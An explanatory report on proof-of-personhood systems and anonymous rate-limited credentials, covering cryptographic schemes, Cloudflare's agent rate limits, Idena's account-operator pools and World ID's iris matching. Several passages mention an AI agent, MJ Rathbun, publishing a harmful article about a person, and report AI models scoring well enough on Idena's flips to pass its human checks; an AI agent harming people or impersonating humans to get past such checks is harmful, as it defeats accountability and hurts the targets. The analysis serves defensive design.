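Doubts about central identity checks predate the 2024 proposal. According to Porcelli, the designers of SybilGuard, an earlier defence based on social connections, thought that a globally trusted authority would be hard to establish and that requests for sensitive information would scare users away. Adler and colleagues respond by proposing a choice of issuers and limits on what each one stores. Ide and Sharma's interviews suggest that people would also need a way to tell whether an issuer was keeping its promises.

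*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) objects more broadly that systems that give each person one identity control who gets in but do not necessarily stop someone from accumulating influence afterwards. Their guarantees also hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them. Adler and colleagues had conceded much of the point about resale. Limiting accounts does not resolve the objection about influence, since one verified person can still buy advertising or pay other verified people to post.

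Porcelli's main complaint is that personhood credentials are "a concept and a framework without a deployment" and that the proposal does not name an issuer. The framework he means is *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which formalizes the idea. Whether he is right about deployment depends on what counts as a deployment. Ide and Sharma count World ID, which by its own count has verified about 18 million people, as an implementation. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether existing systems met their requirements.

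Since 2024, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, in *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials*, has urged developers to build such systems, though two of its members, Microsoft and SpruceID, had contributed to the 2024 proposal. Thiolliere (2026), in *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works*, describes a mechanism being developed and tested for the Polkadot blockchain that combines anonymous proofs with a recurring game in which people recognise one another.

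The European Union may offer a larger opportunity because its law requires every member state to provide residents with a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet must contain a set of identity data that is unique within that state. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check this data and give each person a limited number of blind-signed tokens. Websites would accept the tokens without learning who the visitor is. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make a similar arrangement for proving age available by the end of the year.

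But the wallets cannot yet enforce one credential per person as Porcelli's design requires. His issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and the current specification lets users hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer or delete one and create another. Users could therefore get more tokens by creating new pseudonyms. EU planners have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement, but no wallet release includes it.

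Porcelli's design would let people give tokens to their AI agents, but a website could not tell an agent working for its owner from one using rented tokens. The site could end a session and make the visitor spend another token, but it could not ban the operator of a harmful agent because visitors would have no lasting pseudonym.

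## Anonymous credentials that expose a user who exceeds a limit

Conditional anonymity can deter abuse even when a website cannot link a user's visits, because users stay anonymous only until they break a rule that everyone knows in advance. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that lets its holder authenticate anonymously up to *n* times in each period. If the holder exceeds *n*, anyone who receives the authentication messages can calculate the holder's public key, so nobody has to decide to unmask them.

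The main example is a car sensor that reports dangerous roads. Drivers do not want the reports to show where they have been, but if the reports are completely anonymous, someone who captures one sensor can flood the traffic service with false data. In the other example, a million people play an online game on a single licence.

### Single-use tokens

The issuer gives each user a "dispenser" that refills itself with *n* tokens each period, so the user needs to contact the issuer only once. The dispenser contains the user's private key, a random seed and the issuer's signature on both. The issuer signs the key and seed without seeing them, so it cannot recognise the tokens later.

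Suppose Maria's dispenser allows three tokens an hour, numbered 0, 1 and 2. To use one, her software sends a serial number *S* and a tag *E*:

S = F(seed, 0, hour, token number)

E = pk × M^R, where M = F(seed, 1, hour, token number)

F is a pseudorandom function, which means the same inputs always give the same output, but the outputs look random to anyone without the seed. Maria's public key is *pk*, *M* is a mask that hides it, and *R* is a new random number that the service picks each time. Her software also proves in zero knowledge that it computed both values from a key and seed that the issuer signed, and that the token number is below three.

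If Maria authenticates a fourth time within the hour, she has to reuse a token number. The service then finds the same serial number twice in its records, with two tags that contain the same *pk* and *M* but different values of *R*. Dividing one tag by the other cancels *pk* and leaves *M* raised to the difference between the two random numbers. The service knows that difference, so it can work out *M* and then *pk*, neither of which it could work out from a single tag.

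To enforce a joint limit, services have to submit the serial numbers they receive to a shared database. Otherwise Maria could spend the same three tokens on every service without anyone noticing.

An issuer can trace an exposed key to a person only if it has a record of whose key it is. In the 2006 scheme, the issuer authenticates each user at enrolment and stores a record with the public key, so it can identify a user who exceeds the limit. The 2024 personhood-credentials proposal allows issuers to keep no such record. Uniqueness also depends on the issuer giving each person only one dispenser.

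Camenisch and colleagues describe extensions that make the penalty harsher. In one, users give the issuer their encrypted seed, and reusing a single token reveals the value that decrypts the seed. The issuer can then calculate the serial numbers of all that user's tokens, past and future. Another extension lets a service prove to outsiders that a user cheated. The paper proves that nobody can frame an honest user in this way, provided the user's private key stays secret.

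The scheme needs far less computation than an earlier design by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen, which allowed only one use per period. The earlier design required 57 + 68*k* exponentiations, the slow step in this kind of cryptography, to keep a cheater's chance of success to 1 in 2^*k*. That comes to 1,417 when *k* is 20, the lowest value that Camenisch and colleagues suggest. Their scheme needs 13 for the same task and 35 when it allows several uses per period.

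### Allowing for accidents

A sensor that resets might lose its record of having already sent a reading and send another. Under the basic scheme, this mistake would reveal its public key. Camenisch and colleagues call such a repeat a glitch, and their extended scheme tolerates up to *m* glitches in a set interval, such as a year. Users with no glitches remain anonymous and unlinkable. Those with between one and *m* glitches also remain anonymous, but the service can link their repeated tokens to one another under a pseudonym. More than *m* glitches reveal the user's public key.

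The extension adds a tag to each token that hides the user's pseudonym, and a single repeat reveals that pseudonym. It also adds *m* masks to the tag containing the public key. Each mask is another unknown, so the service needs *m* + 1 glitches before it has enough equations to solve for the key. The added computation and storage grow in proportion to *m*.

If the allowance of glitches resets each year, a cheat could use it up on 31 December and again on 1 January. Another version therefore counts glitches over any run of *W* consecutive periods, but each token must carry a separate set of tags for every run that includes its period. If periods last an hour and the limit covers any week, each token needs 168 sets of tags.

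A clock that goes backwards can also expose an honest user. The software restarts at token 0 whenever the period changes, so if its clock returns to an earlier hour, it will reuse that hour's serial numbers. Camenisch and colleagues recommend checking that the clock has not gone backwards since the last use. They also warn that attackers might manipulate the servers that set the time on users' devices.

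### The mechanism in small numbers

Rate-limiting nullifiers, which developers use mainly on blockchain and peer-to-peer networks, achieve a similar result with the equation of a straight line. According to the Rate-Limiting Nullifier documentation, a new member puts something of value at stake and adds a hash of their secret to the group's Merkle tree. Each message then includes a zero-knowledge proof of membership and one point on a line:

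y = secret + slope × x

In Vac's *RLN v1*, a specification for the protocol, *x* is a hash of the message and the slope is a hash of the secret and the current period. Each message also carries a hash of the slope. This hash stays the same throughout the period, so other members can tell that two messages came from one sender without knowing who it is.

Suppose a member's secret is 7, the slope for this period is 3, and arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept. If the first message has *x* = 2, then *y* is 7 + 3×2 = 13, which reduces to 2, so the message reveals the point (2, 2). If a second message in the same period has *x* = 5, then *y* is 7 + 3×5 = 22, which reduces to 0, so that message reveals (5, 0).

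Someone who sees only (2, 2) learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with some slope. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, or 1 with a slope of 6. Someone who also sees the second point can calculate the secret. Between the two points, *x* rises by 3 and *y* changes by −2, which is 9 modulo 11, so the slope is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. The secret is therefore 2 − 3×2 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

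A real secret has to be far larger. The slope is a hash of the secret, so an attacker with one point could test each possible secret in turn, and 11 guesses would take almost no time.

Two technical errors can expose members who kept to the limit. The first is allowing *x* to be 0, which makes *y* the secret itself. Electisec (2023) rated this risk as critical in an audit of the code. The second can occur when people use one secret in several apps. PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains that each app must add its own fixed random value to the calculation. Otherwise, a person who sends one message in each of two apps during the same period reveals two points on the same line.

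PSE's version can also allow more than one message per period. It includes a message number in the calculation of the slope, so a member with a limit of five has five lines and reveals the secret only by using one of them twice.

When a member exceeds the limit, anyone who recovers the member's secret can remove them from the group and trigger the loss of their stake, without knowing their name. Like other collateral, a stake does not show that each member is a different person.

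### Opening, blocking and one pseudonym per service

A group signature lets any member of a group sign a message while showing only that some member signed it. An "opener" holds a key that reveals which one. This could have helped Shambaugh, because the opener could identify the signer after a single harmful article. But everyone must trust the opener, who could just as easily unmask a critic. Camenisch and colleagues chose not to give a third party power over honest users. They estimated that including such a party in their scheme would add only a few exponentiations per use, so the main drawback is the trust it requires. Sharing the key among several openers would reduce the risk of abuse. China's identity layer for agents leaves identification to institutions.

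Anonymous blocklisting lets a service ban people without learning who they are. The service adds a record of the offending session to a blocklist, and everyone who logs in afterwards must prove in zero knowledge that none of the entries came from them, which the banned person cannot do. Users don't have to trust an opener, a party who can reveal their identity. However, the service decides what counts as an offence, and a ban works only if the issuer doesn't give the banned person a new credential.

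The proof requires more computation and data as the blocklist grows. *PEREA* (2008) reports that under BLAC, an earlier system, each login against a list of 1,600 entries required 1.68 seconds of computation by the service and 431.8 KB of data. At that rate, an agent that logged in 1,000 times a day would use 28 minutes of server time and about 430 MB of data. *PEREA* proposes a more efficient method.

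Crites, Kiayias and Sarencheh (2024) took another approach with Sybil-resilient anonymous signatures, or SyRA. As with a nullifier, each person gets one pseudonym per context, but they can also sign messages with it. A website can therefore ban a pseudonym after one harmful message. However, the website can also link everything the user does under that pseudonym.

In the later version, *SyRA* (2025), several issuers can jointly turn an existing identifier into a unique secret key, even if the identifier is easy to guess. This should make bans more durable, because someone who lost their phone could get the same key again and would have the same pseudonyms. However, users would have to trust the issuers not to collude. If the identifier determines the key, enough dishonest issuers could presumably recreate the key of anyone whose identifier they knew.

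### Rate limits for AI agents

In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed using anonymous credentials to limit how much each person's agents can do on a website. Agents on the same AI platform use the same software and a small range of internet addresses, so a website that blocks the source of an attack may block everyone on the platform, including people whose agents are only ordering a pizza. Under the proposal, the platform would let each logged-in user obtain a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour. The platform would know who its customers were, but the website would see only valid tokens. The limit applies to each person only if the platform prevents people from opening several accounts.

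Cloudflare compared two designs under consideration at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) resembles the 2006 dispenser because its holder obtains it once and can use it up to a fixed number of times, including on several websites at once. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes the other design, ACT, in which a token holds a hidden balance. The user spends part of the balance and receives a new token for the rest, without the issuer learning how much is left.

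Issuing one ARC credential for 1,000 uses took Cloudflare's server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens. The server took longer to check a credential than a single-use token, needing 0.74 milliseconds for ARC and about 1.8 for ACT, compared with 0.06 for the token. An ACT user also had to send 1,867 bytes each time. These delays and message sizes are small, but both designs require the issuer and the website to share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites that use Cloudflare.

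Neither ARC nor ACT identifies a user who exceeds the limit. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) explains that an ARC holder who exceeds the limit has to repeat a number, which lets the server link the two uses. Unlike in the 2006 scheme, the server does not learn the holder's public key. An ACT issuer rejects a token that has already been spent.

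Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, his slides for the IETF's 124th meeting, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring anonymous credit tokens (ACT) for limiting AI agents. He gave three reasons for preferring ACT: only one request can use a token at a time, the issuer can revoke access by refusing to return a token, and different users can have different limits.

The IETF group responsible for ARC stopped work on it on 22 July 2026 because the group could not find an attractive version that would remain unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026). An attacker could record messages now and link them once such a computer exists. Schlesinger and Katz describe ACT's unlinkability as information-theoretic, which means no amount of computing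 power can break it.

*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), from the same month, describes a broader system that can use ACT. It grew out of Mozilla's proposed browser tokens. An "anchor", such as a website where the user has a paid account, vouches for the user. A "moderator" then issues a credential and adjusts its limit according to the user's behaviour. As in Mozilla's design, an agent can present its user's credential, and the user bears the consequences. The credential does not show whether the user or an agent made a request, so it provides no evidence of which agent acted.

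Schlesinger and colleagues calculate a malicious user's total access as *X* × *E*, where *X* is the number of requests the user can make before losing a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements from anchors. The moderator cannot see which anchor vouched for a user, so, as Mozilla points out, it has to give every user the starting limit that suits the least reliable anchor. MoLE's July draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, which has opened a mailing list to discuss it.

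### Copies, hijacking and single acts

Camenisch and colleagues wrote about sensors and game licences, so applying their results to AI agents takes some inference. Their scheme builds on work meant to reveal when someone had copied a sensor. Operators copy agents for ordinary reasons, such as running several tasks at once or restoring a backup, and the scheme cannot distinguish such copying from cheating.

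Suppose Maria can use up to ten tokens an hour and starts three copies of her agent from the same saved state. Each copy uses three tokens, for a total of nine, which is within her limit. But every copy started at token 0, so tokens 0, 1 and 2 each appear three times, and the basic scheme would reveal Maria's public key. Even an allowance of five glitches would not protect her, because there were six repeats.

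The newer drafts describe the technical problem, though not this example. Yun and colleagues warn that reusing a saved state can make uses of ARC linkable. Schlesinger and colleagues require software to treat a token as spent as soon as presentation begins, and advise discarding any token whose status is uncertain. If copies of an agent followed these rules, they might lose access but would not expose their operator.

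*Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) notes that standard rate-limiting nullifiers tie identity, permission to send and the penalty to one secret key. An operator with many agents could share the key among them and risk accidental exposure, or register each agent separately. Separate registration would raise the operator's total limit, which defeats the purpose of a limit per person.

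Hijacking is a more serious danger. Camenisch and colleagues considered sensors that an attacker had captured. Exposing a captured sensor is useful because it shows which device to replace, but exposing a hijacked agent's key may identify an operator who did nothing wrong. By inference, an attacker who controlled a dissident's agent could deliberately exceed its limit to unmask the dissident. The paper's protection against framing would not help, since the agent would have produced the evidence with the operator's real key. With a rate-limiting nullifier, the operator could also lose their stake.

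As a safeguard, an operator could keep the secret and the counter in a separate program that issues tokens to all of its agents and stops issuing them at the limit. A hijacked agent could then waste tokens but could not expose its operator, and parallel copies would no longer reuse each other's tokens. This would work only if the attacker could not also take over that program. A dishonest operator could bypass the program, but exceeding the limit would then expose them, as the scheme intends.

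Even a perfectly reliable count does not measure harm. Camenisch and colleagues claim only to limit how much false data a captured sensor can send, so the sensor can send false data up to that limit and remain anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* acknowledges that anonymity makes some patterns of abuse harder to detect, including attempts to log in with stolen passwords. It adds that two clients can work together to exceed a limit if they use different websites.

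Counting uses would not have revealed MJ Rathbun's operator, because publishing the article about Shambaugh needed only one token. An ACT issuer could have refused to return a token if it had recognised the harm during that request. After returning one, the issuer could no longer have told which token belonged to the agent, so a complaint from Shambaugh would have come too late. Anonymous blocklisting could still have worked if the website had kept the record of the session in which the agent published the article.

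## Idena: a simultaneous human test and the people who ran others' accounts

Testing everyone at the same moment can limit each person to one credential without a register of faces or passports. Ford and Strauss called their yearly gatherings for this purpose "pseudonym parties." Douceur had shown that tests of computers must also be simultaneous to enforce such a limit.

In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge Chavez, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues proposed PoPCoin, a cryptocurrency based on proof of personhood. Existing cryptocurrencies gave the most influence to people who could afford computing power or large holdings of coins, whereas PoPCoin would rely on verified people. Its designers hoped it could lead to an experimental basic income. Bryan Ford, who co-wrote both papers, argued in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that every real person should have the right to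 participate online regardless of identity, and that this right needs protection from theft, loss and coercion.

Idena moved the simultaneous test online and paid people to take it. The test kept out bots, but by May 2022 a few operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts.

### How Idena tests people

Idena is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. An anonymous team started the project in October 2018, according to Idena's white paper, and launched the network in August 2019. Newcomers need an invitation from a verified member, and Idena limits the number of invitations to slow down attackers. It does not ask for a name, document or scan.

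The test consists of puzzles called flips. Each flip shows the same four images in two different orders, and only one order tells a story. In one example, someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Members create the flips from pairs of random words.

Every one to three weeks, all participants log in at the same time and have two minutes to solve six flips. They then decide the correct answers by majority in a longer session, and flips without enough agreement don't count. A commenter in the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* estimated that a flip takes 12 to 15 seconds, so six would take 72 to 90 seconds. Someone unusually fast might pass the test for two accounts, but the commenter thought nobody could do so consistently for three.

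An account can become "verified" after two sessions and "human" after four. It earns coins called IDNA for passing the test and for running a node, one of the computers that maintain the ledger. Originally, each account had to run its own node, which gave it one vote.

Idena also tried to prevent people from selling accounts. It locks 20% of an account's earnings as a stake, which the owner can withdraw only by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the private key could therefore close the account after the sale and take the stake. The buyer would also have to pass the test every few weeks.

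### Finding the hidden operators

These measures discouraged sales, but they did not stop people from handing over control of their accounts while continuing to take the test. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined Idena from its launch to May 2022, using its public ledger, community chats and private messages from operators. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its coins, although their findings are unflattering to the project.

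The first sign of trouble was groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. The money went on to cryptocurrency exchanges and never returned to the accounts. This suggested that one program had access to all their private keys. Modified versions of Idena's software also let people take the test without seeing their keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the test, or found others to take it, in exchange for local currency.

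Idena added watermarks to the puzzles to alert participants, but the pools kept growing. In March 2021, it let accounts openly join a pool that ran one node and had one vote for all its members. The operator could now collect the rewards without knowing members' private keys. Idena called this delegation, though it gave the operator far more power than a limited grant to an AI agent would.

The change made pools visible but also more profitable. Ohlhaver and colleagues express an operator's profit as follows:

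Before: profit = *a* × (*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

After: profit = *a* × (*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

Here *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are the rewards per account for passing the test and running a node, *t* is the cost of a participant's time, and *n* is the cost of a node. An Idena proposal later put the cost of renting a node's server at $7 to $10 a month. At that price, an operator with 500 accounts would save roughly $3,500 to $5,000 a month by replacing 500 nodes with one.

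Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

To find out who controlled the pools, Ohlhaver and colleagues manually checked all 31 that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or closed together and for money flowing to the operator. Many accounts had handed over coins they earned before joining, when the operator had not yet provided any service. All 31 pools showed coordinated transactions, and all but two clearly matched the expected pattern of payments. Transfers between pools showed that some shared an operator, so the 31 pools had 23 operators in total.

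The study gives these approximate shares for May 2022. The groups overlap, since the largest operators are also included among the pools.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts outside pools | 27% | 18% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| 23 operators of the largest pools | At least 40% | 48% |
| Three largest of those operators | 19% | 24% |

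The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties on the network. Their true share of accounts may have been higher, because the researchers did not check 84 other pools of more than 15 accounts each, which held 21.5% of all accounts. An operator could also have controlled accounts outside any pool.

### Pay and consent

The ledger records what accounts earned but not what operators paid the people who took the tests. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per testing period, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues assumed participants spent about 15 minutes per period. For comparison, they estimated median hourly earnings at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where two of the largest operators were based.

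If operators paid local wages, they could have kept an estimated $4 to $55 or so per hour of a participant's work. Some participants may have received nothing. An operator in Egypt shared a video of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

Ohlhaver and colleagues call the operators "puppeteers" and distinguish two kinds of "puppets". Some did not know their accounts had private keys. Others knew their keys but did not understand what an operator could do with them.

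Operators described their work as a service. They ran the nodes, updated the software and exchanged the coins for local currency. One said that some people had left and then come back. A willing customer and an exploited worker could produce the same transactions on the ledger.

The researchers concluded that exploitation was more likely than legitimate account management. They found no advertising for such a service, no legal disputes and no complaints from participants on Idena's forums. Two operators who together controlled about 14% of accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because satisfied customers have little reason to complain and other participants may not have known about the forums.

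The evidence that some people controlled others' accounts is much stronger than the evidence about whether the account holders consented. Control matters most for accountability, because even a participant who willingly hands over a private key no longer decides what the account does.

### Changes to the rewards

Accounts outside pools were a minority by May 2022, but they held about 89% of the votes because each pool had only one vote. This majority helped them change the rules. Pools could regain votes by releasing their accounts, so Zen (2022) had proposed in *IIP-3* restricting the votes of accounts that left a pool.

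Idena then tied rewards more closely to each account's stake, the number of coins it had locked up. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed replacing the reward for an account's age with one based on its stake raised to the power of 0.9, so an account with 1,000 times the stake of another would receive about 500 times the reward. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) extended this formula to rewards for running nodes. Pools that sold their coins as soon as they received them would therefore earn less.

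midenaio modelled the change using data from one testing period. In the model, the share of node rewards going to people running nodes on their own rose from 5.5% to 21.6%, and the share going directly to pools with more than 50 accounts fell from 47% to 32%.

The formula still favours operators with many accounts if they lock up coins. Ten accounts that each stake 10,000 IDNA together earn 26% more than one account that stakes 100,000. Spreading a fixed stake over 500 accounts would earn 86% more than keeping it in one. midenaio expected pools to do this and considered it good for security, since larger stakes would make accounts riskier to sell.

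According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, one of the three largest pools disappeared after the node rewards changed, and the Indonesian pool closed after further changes to rewards for invitations and flips. The timing does not prove that the new rules caused this, because the coin's value had also been falling. In June 2023, *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) reported another form of abuse, in which people verified an account, closed it to collect the reward for accepting an invitation, and repeated the process with a new invitation.

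### Can AI pass the test?

Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots had not managed to create fake accounts up to May 2022. AI models have since become much better at solving flips. Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025), in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, tested models on flips from Idena's early sessions, leaving out flips without a clear majority answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 77.9% using another model's written descriptions of the images. Combining the answers of 15 models raised the score to 85.2%. People answered 95.3% correctly.

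Plesner and colleagues report that Idena requires a score of 75% for verified status, and a score of 92% with at least 24 flips solved for human status. If the errors of the 15-model combination were independent, it would have about a 91% chance of getting at least nine of 12 flips right, enough for verified status. It would have only an 11% chance of getting the 23 out of 24 needed for human status, compared with 69% for someone with the average human score. Verified accounts can already vote and earn rewards, so an attacker would not need human status.

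These figures understate what AI can do now. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably better at reasoning about images. The Decoder's *A Zelda puzzle proves AI models can crack gaming riddles* reports that Google's Gemini 3, working from a screenshot, solved a puzzle that required planning several moves ahead. One puzzle of a different kind doesn't show how well newer models would score on flips, and Idena began adding noise to its images in August 2022 to make them harder for AI. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on current models failing the test.

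Hidden pools also made the puzzles easier for AI to solve. midenaio's *IIP-7* (2022) reported that large pools created flips centrally and often reused templates that AI could learn, such as a story about someone waking up. Idena responded by offering larger rewards for additional flips, which mostly came from independent users and small pools.

Once AI can reliably pass a simultaneous test, the test no longer limits each person to one account. An operator could run a copy of a model for every account without paying anyone. Making the puzzles harder might keep out some models, but it would also exclude more people. Pseudonym parties avoid this problem because they require people to attend in person.

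### Lending a verified account to an agent

An operator can get past a test that AI cannot pass by paying people to take it. After the session, the operator can give the account to an AI agent, and a website's check of the account will show that a unique human passed the test. Porcelli cites Idena's pools as a warning for his own token design.

Suppose a marketplace allows one AI agent per Idena account, and an operator wants to run 500. Even if the operator gave each participant the full median reward of $14, the cost would be $7,000 per testing period, and Idena would supply that money in coins. The participants would become straw operators. If the marketplace banned one account, the operator would still have 499 others, and the person who took the test for the banned account would lose access to the marketplace.

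Pseudonym parties have the same weakness. An organiser can verify that each person receives only one certificate but cannot stop anyone from selling it outside.

Idena's experience does not show how common it would be for operators to run other people's accounts in a system that pays nothing for holding one. Operators on Idena could make money immediately by selling coins, and letting pools share a node made this more profitable. Without such rewards, an operator would need another way to profit, such as selling fake reviews or using agents to get around a limit on purchases. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect operators to start paying people for continued participation once selling accounts becomes difficult. They point to reports that people have sold iris-verified World ID accounts as a possible earlier stage, but a study of one network cannot establish that others will follow the same path.

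Stronger privacy could make hidden control harder to detect. Ohlhaver and colleagues could identify the pools because Idena accounts have permanent addresses and their transactions are public. If websites could not link different uses of a credential, they would not see 500 accounts acting together or sending money to the same operator. The operator might still reveal the connection, for example by running all the agents from one internet address.

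Idena's stake would not compensate anyone an account has harmed either. Idena can destroy some or all of the stake when the account repeatedly fails or misses the test, but the victim receives none of it. If MJ Rathbun's operator had rented an Idena account, Shambaugh might have found the person who solved the flips without learning who ran the agent.

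## World ID: iris enrolment, account sales and regulators

World ID uses a single scan of a person's irises instead of recurring puzzles like Idena's. The project launched as Worldcoin and gave its cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agreed to a scan. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, now promotes it mainly as a way to distinguish people from bots. Software that can solve Idena's puzzles has no irises to scan, but people can still hand over an account after the scan, as Idena's participants did after the puzzles.

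### From the Orb to an iris code

Applicants visit an Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises. Its software converts each iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 bits that records the pattern of light and dark. A second string, the mask, marks the bits that eyelashes or other obstructions make unreliable. Two scans of the same iris may differ slightly (Citation Needed, *Worldcoin*), so the system measures how much two codes differ instead of looking for an exact match.

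*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system compares two iris codes. It discards every bit that either code's mask marks as unreliable, then calculates the distance, which is the share of the remaining bits that differ. Suppose a newcomer's code is 10110100, a stored code is 10010110, and eyelashes cover the last two bits. The first six bits, 101101 and 100101, differ in one place, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits. If the distance is below a set threshold, the system treats the newcomer as already enrolled.

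People do not hold their heads at the same angle each time, so the system repeats the comparison with 31 slightly rotated versions of the code for each eye. With 18 million people enrolled, checking one newcomer requires about 1.1 billion comparisons. The system that Bloemen and colleagues built for World could do 4.29 billion a second, so the search would take about a quarter of a second.

### What a false-match rate means for 18 million people

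A false match occurs when the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled, which shuts out an honest person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before, which gives that person a second credential. Lowering the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Even a tiny false-match rate matters when the system compares a newcomer with everyone. If *p* is the rate for one comparison and *N* is the number of people enrolled, the chance of at least one false match is

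1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's white paper, cites a false match rate of 1.1 in 10 million for one eye, reported by John Daugman, the inventor of iris codes. If 18 million people were enrolled, a new applicant would falsely match two of them on average and would have an 86% chance of matching at least one, so a system that used only one eye would turn away most honest applicants.

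Requiring both eyes to match lowers the false-match rate from *p*, the rate for a single eye, to *p*², if errors in the two eyes are independent. Accepting a match on either eye roughly doubles the single-eye rate. The table shows the results of both rules for the three sets of error rates in the white paper, with 18 million people enrolled.

| Source of the rates | False-match rate per eye | Newcomer wrongly rejected if either eye is enough | Newcomer wrongly rejected if both eyes must match | Returning person missed if both eyes must match |
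|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Daugman | 1.1 in 10 million | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC's software | 1 in 100 million | 30% | 1 in 556 million | 8.8% |
| World's early estimate for outdoor use | 1 in 1 million | Almost 100% | 1 in 56,000 | 1.0% |

The white paper concludes that rejecting an applicant when either eye matches an existing user stops working at a few million users, and that a system for billions must require both eyes to match. Bloemen and colleagues, however, say the second eye is checked to avoid missing a returning user, which suggests that a match on either eye is enough for rejection. Under that rule, a system with 18 million users would need a false-match rate of about one in 3.6 billion per eye to keep wrongful rejections below 1%.

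World's published tests are too small to establish such a rate. The *IRIS Performance Card* reports that World's software missed fewer than one in 10,000 genuine matches at a false-match rate of one in a million. The test made about 2.6 million comparisons using images of 98 people, most of them paid participants, so its false-match rate is based on about three errors. Checking one newcomer against 18 million people involves 18 million pairs of people, about seven times the number of comparisons in the whole test.

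*IREX 10*, a continuing evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, independently tests iris software on up to 500,000 enrolled people. That is one thirty-sixth of World's claimed total, and NIST expects searches to become harder as a database grows. NIST also finds that misses tend to occur when someone blinks, moves or looks away. These problems usually affect both eyes at once, so the table's assumption that the two eyes' errors are independent is doubtful. Someone trying to enrol twice could look away on purpose, although the Orb's image-quality checks should catch many such attempts.

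### Splitting the codes among several computers

A central database of iris codes would be dangerous because people cannot replace their eyes after a leak. World therefore uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without sharing their data with one another.

Suppose the system needs to store the number 1 on three computers. It could give them 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21, and keep only the last digit of the total. Any one of these numbers looks random on its own. The computers can add two hidden numbers by each adding its own pieces, but they have to exchange disguised data to multiply. Bloemen and colleagues reduced this exchange by rewriting the count of differing bits as

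differences = (ones in A) + (ones in B) − 2 × (places where both have a one)

For the six-bit codes above, this gives 4 + 3 − 2×3 = 1. Only the last term needs multiplication, and the computers can calculate it for a whole code in one small exchange. For a database of a million codes, the change cut the data they had to send from about 3 GB to 2 MB.

The first version of World's system used two computers and the second used three, according to Least Authority's security audit notice, *World* (2024). A new system followed in 2025, and Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names its operators as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, which oversees the project, runs any of the computers.

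The previous system revealed the distances between codes to the computers that ran it. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), the new one reveals only whether there was a match, and it splits up the masks as well as the codes.

*BioBind* (2026) notes that World's published protocol assumes that most of the computers are honest and that all are "semi-honest", meaning that their operators follow the protocol but may study the data they receive. Splitting up the codes does not by itself prove that the code the system checked is the one it stored, or that the credential went to the person in front of the camera. It also does not determine how the system handles simultaneous requests. If a dishonest Orb operator could submit one scan twice at the same moment, both searches might finish before the system had stored either code. *BioBind*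 proposes checks to prevent such errors but does not report an attack on World.

### Version 4.0 and its nullifiers

World released World ID 4.0 on 17 April 2026. Earlier credentials were tied to a single device. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that people now have an account they can use on several devices and recover if they lose a device. Coinlive describes the account as a record in a public registry that lists the keys allowed to act for it. The holder can replace or cancel a key and can appoint a recovery agent in case they lose access.

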